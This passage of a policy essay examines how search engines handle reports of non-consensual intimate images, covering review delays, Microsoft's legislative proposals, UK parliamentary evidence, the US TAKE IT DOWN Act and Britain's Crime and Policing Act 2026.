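It is unclear how far Google had got with hash matching by 2026. PPC Land wrote in February as if it were already in place, but its account seems to rest on the September announcement. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) introduced the reporting process that Google launched that month. A victim can now click on an image in the results, choose the option for a sexual image of herself and report several images at once. She can also ask Google to filter explicit results from similar searches. This is an improvement on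 filling in separate forms, but she still has to find the images first.

### Checking reports before acting on them

Both companies review a reported image before they delist it, and several MPs thought they should delist it first. Rachel Taylor asked why they didn't take the image down, review it and put it back if necessary. Catherine Fookes thought they should follow the precautionary principle. Kent, like Gregoire, told the Women and Equalities Committee that the reason was that people abuse reporting systems. Kent also worried about automatically removing a picture of current events. Gregoire added that people who abuse the systems choose the most serious categories because they know companies review those first.

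Gregoire's estimate that 50% to 60% of reports are unactionable seems to cover all kinds of complaints. For NCII alone, about a third of the 1,086 removal requests in 2025 were unactionable. Some of that third were probably honest requests that fell outside the policy.

At that volume, hiding every reported image until a reviewer checked it would have meant wrongly hiding about one image a day, which is a small harm. But the number would rise if people learned that any report hid a picture, and Gregoire's bots could then hide a news photograph just when it mattered.

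Delay also does harm, because people can download a picture and post it again while it stays in the results. Mortimer told the committee that a few surviving copies are enough to put a victim "back to square one". Nobody can recall copies that strangers have saved, so this harm is harder to undo than hiding a photograph by mistake, which a search engine can reverse.

This seems a good reason to hide explicit images first and review them afterwards. Search engines already use software to recognise explicit pictures for their filters, and it should be able to tell a nude from a portcullis or a street protest. Most of the mistakes would then involve lawful pornography, and hiding that from search results for a few hours would do little harm. A person would still need to review a photograph of a woman without her headscarf.

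Gregoire didn't explain why Bing can't suspend an image during a review, though Bing can evidently remove a link once a reviewer has decided. Putting links back may be the difficult part. Google can hide a page only from searches that include the person's name, a milder option that it could use while it checks a report.

The companies haven't said exactly how long review takes, which makes its drawbacks harder to judge. Microsoft aims for hours, and Kent would say only that Google was "definitely quicker than a week". She promised the committee precise data, but the committee's list of publications up to February 2026 includes no letter from Google after the hearing. Google also gave no average review time when it launched its new form, as PPC Land pointed out. A woman who reports a picture there can't know whether to expect it to disappear the same day.

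## What Microsoft and others want the law to require

In its white paper *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, published on 30 July 2024, Microsoft asked Congress and the states to close gaps in US law on NCII. Victims could sue under a 2022 federal law, but no federal criminal law dealt specifically with the abuse. Most states had criminal laws, but these varied widely. Many did not clearly cover deepfakes, and some applied only if prosecutors could prove that the perpetrator wanted to hurt the victim.

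### What the white paper proposes

Microsoft wants legislators to criminalise knowingly making or sharing NCII, real or synthetic, whether or not the offender meant to cause distress. The question of intent matters most for deepfakes, because their makers often don't mean to hurt the woman in the picture.

The company endorsed two bills. The SHIELD Act, which the Senate had passed unanimously earlier that month, would make it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent. The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act would do the same for digitally altered images and let victims sue. Microsoft said the second bill would also make AI services liable unless they had made good-faith efforts to restrict deepfakes and offered victims a remedy. The owner of a nudify app would be exposed to liability, while a company whose safeguards had failed, as Microsoft's did in the Taylor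 Swift case, might not be. That distinction seems reasonable, though much would depend on how much effort courts require as evidence of good faith.

The FBI had already said that AI-generated CSAM was illegal, so Microsoft asked the states to make this explicit in their own laws. Developers test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful content, but US law gives them no clear permission to do this with CSAM. Microsoft asked Congress to clarify the law on such testing and to let companies train detection software on CSAM they lawfully hold, so that the software could recognise new images. It also supported a call from 54 state and territorial attorneys general for an expert commission, and wanted more money for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre received 36 million reports in 2023, of which 4,700 related to synthetic material.

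To help adult victims, Microsoft wanted the federal government to fund helplines and the training of police and judges. Calls to the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's helpline rose from 2,670 in 2018 to 6,600 in 2023, and the Justice Department's office for crime victims had only recently begun to fund it.

Much of the white paper instead concerns a federal law against deepfake fraud, a ban on deceptive AI content in election advertising, and public education. Microsoft also wanted the law to make AI companies label what their systems generate, and to forbid anyone from deceptively removing those labels. Labels wouldn't stop a fake picture from spreading, but they might help a victim whose friends don't believe it is fake, a problem that Sophie Mortimer of the Revenge Porn Helpline described to the Women and Equalities Committee.

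The proposals on NCII place duties on the people who make and share the images and, to a lesser extent, on the companies that supply the tools. None would require a website to remove a picture or a search engine to delist one. Microsoft took the same approach in its letter to senators on 16 September, asking for the SHIELD Act, updated state laws and more money for victims' organisations. It told the senators about Bing's use of StopNCII's hashes but did not suggest requiring other search engines to use them.

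### What Microsoft asked of MPs

Microsoft also produced a British edition of the white paper. Its requests, as summarised in The Decoder's *Fight against AI crime*, were close to the American ones. Courtney Gregoire went further when she gave evidence to the Women and Equalities Committee in November 2024. She said that the law should make the images themselves illegal, as well as their creation, and that a properly funded registry should give victims a single place to report them.

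She also hoped Ofcom would focus on the sites that host the images, some of which charge victims to take them down. She said search engines had a responsibility too, but victims "deserve to get to the place that is hosting this content".

Removing a picture from its host is better than delisting it, because the picture then disappears from every search engine. Microsoft's search business would also benefit if the regulator focused on hosts instead of search engines. But the worst hosts ignore British law. Mortimer told MPs that some have built their whole business on sharing this material and are beyond Ofcom's reach. For pictures on those sites, a duty on search engines may achieve more than a duty on hosts, because Google and Microsoft do business in Britain and Ofcom can fine them.

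Making the images illegal would also affect search. Gail Kent of Google told the committee that Google would then remove them altogether, whereas it now only demotes them. When an MP pressed her, she added that somebody would still have to report an image before Google knew it was non-consensual.

### Whether the law can treat adult images like CSAM

David Wright of SWGfL wanted the images made illegal so that British internet providers could block access to them when a site refuses to remove them, as they can with CSAM. He told the Women and Equalities Committee that his charity had tried to arrange this for adult images, but the providers replied that the content was legal and that blocking it risked censoring the internet.

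The images' legal status also limits the police. Mortimer described a man who had shared secretly taken images of a woman and received a suspended sentence. Afterwards, the police rang the victim to say they had to return his devices with her pictures still on them.

In March 2025 the Women and Equalities Committee recommended making it an offence to possess NCII. It also proposed a registry of images that internet providers would block on request, and a quick, inexpensive civil process in which a court could declare an image to be NCII, add it to the registry and order people to delete it. A new Online Safety Commission would help victims apply. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped lay the foundations of the UK's Online Safety Act, welcomed the report, according to the University of Essex's *Lorna Woods backs new parliamentary report on abuse images* (2025).

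The difficulty is that CSAM is illegal because of what the picture shows. Microsoft wrote in the white paper that people regard it as inherently harmful, "regardless of context". But whether an intimate picture of an adult is legal depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told MPs on 20 November that NCII would have to become illegal "after a process" (Women and Equalities Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). A criminal conviction could serve as that process, but many victims never go to the police, so she preferred a simple online court application like those in some Canadian provinces.

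Woods told the same hearing that the existing approach causes a problem because it makes the sharing illegal, not the image. The first person to post a picture may commit an offence, while others who pass it on without thinking may not. The Online Safety Act can therefore cover some posts of the same picture and not others as it spreads. A court ruling on the image itself would avoid this.

The committee's chair, Sarah Owen, accepted the point about consent. In a letter to the justice minister, published as the Women and Equalities Committee's *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), she wrote that nobody can identify NCII from the image alone and that a second step must establish whether the person consented. This removes much of the disagreement, because the committee wants the same consequences for both kinds of image but accepts that they need different tests.

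A tribunal would be slower, because it would have to consider each application and perhaps hear the other side. Internet providers also generally block web addresses rather than individual pictures, so they would need information that StopNCII doesn't collect. There is a good case for keeping StopNCII alongside a tribunal, because the victim's word is enough for delisting, which is easy to reverse, but a court should decide before providers block a website or the police treat someone as a criminal for having a file.

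The UK government rejected the possession offence in May 2025. SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse* quotes the government's reason, which was that it would be hard to establish whether someone possessed an image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. SWGfL replied that courts already deal with knowledge and belief in CSAM cases. That comparison is weak, because those cases depend on what the defendant knew, not on whether the child consented. A better reply is that prosecutors already have to deal with consent when someone shares an intimate image. But possession is harder in one respect, because couples keep pictures they took together, and it may be unclear whether the consent still holds after they separate.

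The government rejected 14 of the committee's 19 recommendations in whole or in part, by SWGfL's count. It considered the existing civil claims sufficient and gave the example of Georgia Harrison, a campaigner who had won compensation. Owen answered that Harrison had yet to receive any of her £200,000 and would have had to spend much of it on legal costs. McGlynn had told MPs that an ordinary civil case costs at least £10,000. Owen's argument for a cheap tribunal is persuasive, although she admitted there was less evidence than she would like for the one in British Columbia.

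### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the president signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 19 May 2025, the day before the British government published its response. Anyone who knowingly publishes a private intimate image of an adult, or an intimate deepfake of one without their consent, can now go to prison for up to two years. Threatening to do so is also a crime. A deepfake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture.

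Prosecutors have to show either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. This is close to what Microsoft wanted, since prosecutors who can prove harm don't need to prove intent. But the Act does not make it an offence to create an image or to supply the tool used to create it, so a man who makes deepfakes of a colleague and keeps them to himself does not break the law under the Act.

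The removal duty went beyond anything Microsoft had proposed on NCII. Since May 2026, a "covered platform" has had 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this. The duty to find copies is fairly weak because a resized picture is arguably no longer identical.

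The Act probably doesn't cover Bing's search results, though a court could decide otherwise. Congress excluded broadband providers and email from its definition of a covered platform, but it neither included nor excluded search engines. A covered platform has to serve the public and meet one of two tests. The first is that it primarily provides a forum for content from users, which doesn't describe Bing well because Bing finds pages that other websites publish. The second is that its regular business is to "publish, curate, host, or make available" NCII. Congress probably meant this test for sites that deal in the material. A search engine arguably makes such images available every day, but so does almost every large social network, and if that were enough, Congress would hardly have needed the forum test. LinkedIn is almost certainly covered.

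Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would use such a fast procedure to suppress lawful material. The Act's wording partly supports this concern. The criminal offence excludes images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. A person who requests removal must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual. However, the Act contains no specific penalty for lying and gives whoever posted the image no right to contest its removal. Platforms are immune from claims if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, but may face FTC enforcement if they leave NCII online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long wanted a federal criminal law, criticised the removal provision as open to misuse.

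The worry seems realistic, given the bots that Gregoire described to MPs. But Wright told MPs that victims want their pictures removed immediately, "not in a few hours or a few days", and by that standard 48 hours is slow. A mistaken removal is also easier to undo than a delay, so the deadline seems justified on balance. Congress could have kept it and added an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests.

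### The EU and Britain

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive on violence against women. Microsoft praised it in a footnote to the white paper for making clear that synthetic NCII is illegal. Member states have until June 2027 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers someone who makes and publishes a sexual deepfake, but not someone who only makes one. In 2026 EU lawmakers took up a ban on nudification tools as an addition to the AI Act.

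Britain went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The Women and Equalities Committee received notice in January 2026 about bringing the offence into force.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April, gave campaigners several things that the government had resisted, including a registry. The minister, Baroness Levitt, had opposed a statutory register of hashes, arguing that it would duplicate what the Revenge Porn Helpline and technology companies already did voluntarily. In March a member of the House of Lords objected that "voluntary compliance is not a systemic solution", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The Act requires ministers to designate a registry, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*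 gives the helpline as an example.

The Act also makes it a crime to make or supply nudification tools, and requires online platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a report. Individuals who fail to comply can be criminally liable, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026) reports that companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. It also reports that the government wants victims to have to report an image only once for several platforms to remove it.

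The government still did not adopt a general possession offence. Its summary of the changes, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists an offence of taking a screenshot of an intimate image without consent and a power for courts to order people to delete NCII. Such an order could have helped the woman whose pictures the police were about to return. Another law firm, Kingsley Napley, wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act would take effect on 29 June, but British acts often let ministers bring particular duties into force later.

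"Online platforms" may or may not include search engines, but Ofcom's new measures on hash matching clearly cover them. In May 2026 Ofcom added measures for detecting intimate image abuse to its draft code for large general search services, presumably including Google and Bing. A minister laid an amendment on hash matching before Parliament on 1 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and Ofcom expected its changes to come into force in the autumn. The code is a set of recommendations, but a company that doesn't follow it must meet its legal duties another way. Ofcom also has an enforcement programme on NCII and has said it will act against services that lack proactive protections.

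Gregoire had hoped that Ofcom would focus on hosts, but it has also told large search engines to do what Bing was already doing voluntarily. Microsoft will probably have to do little more than it had already agreed to. Google has more to change, since it was still testing the technology in September 2025.
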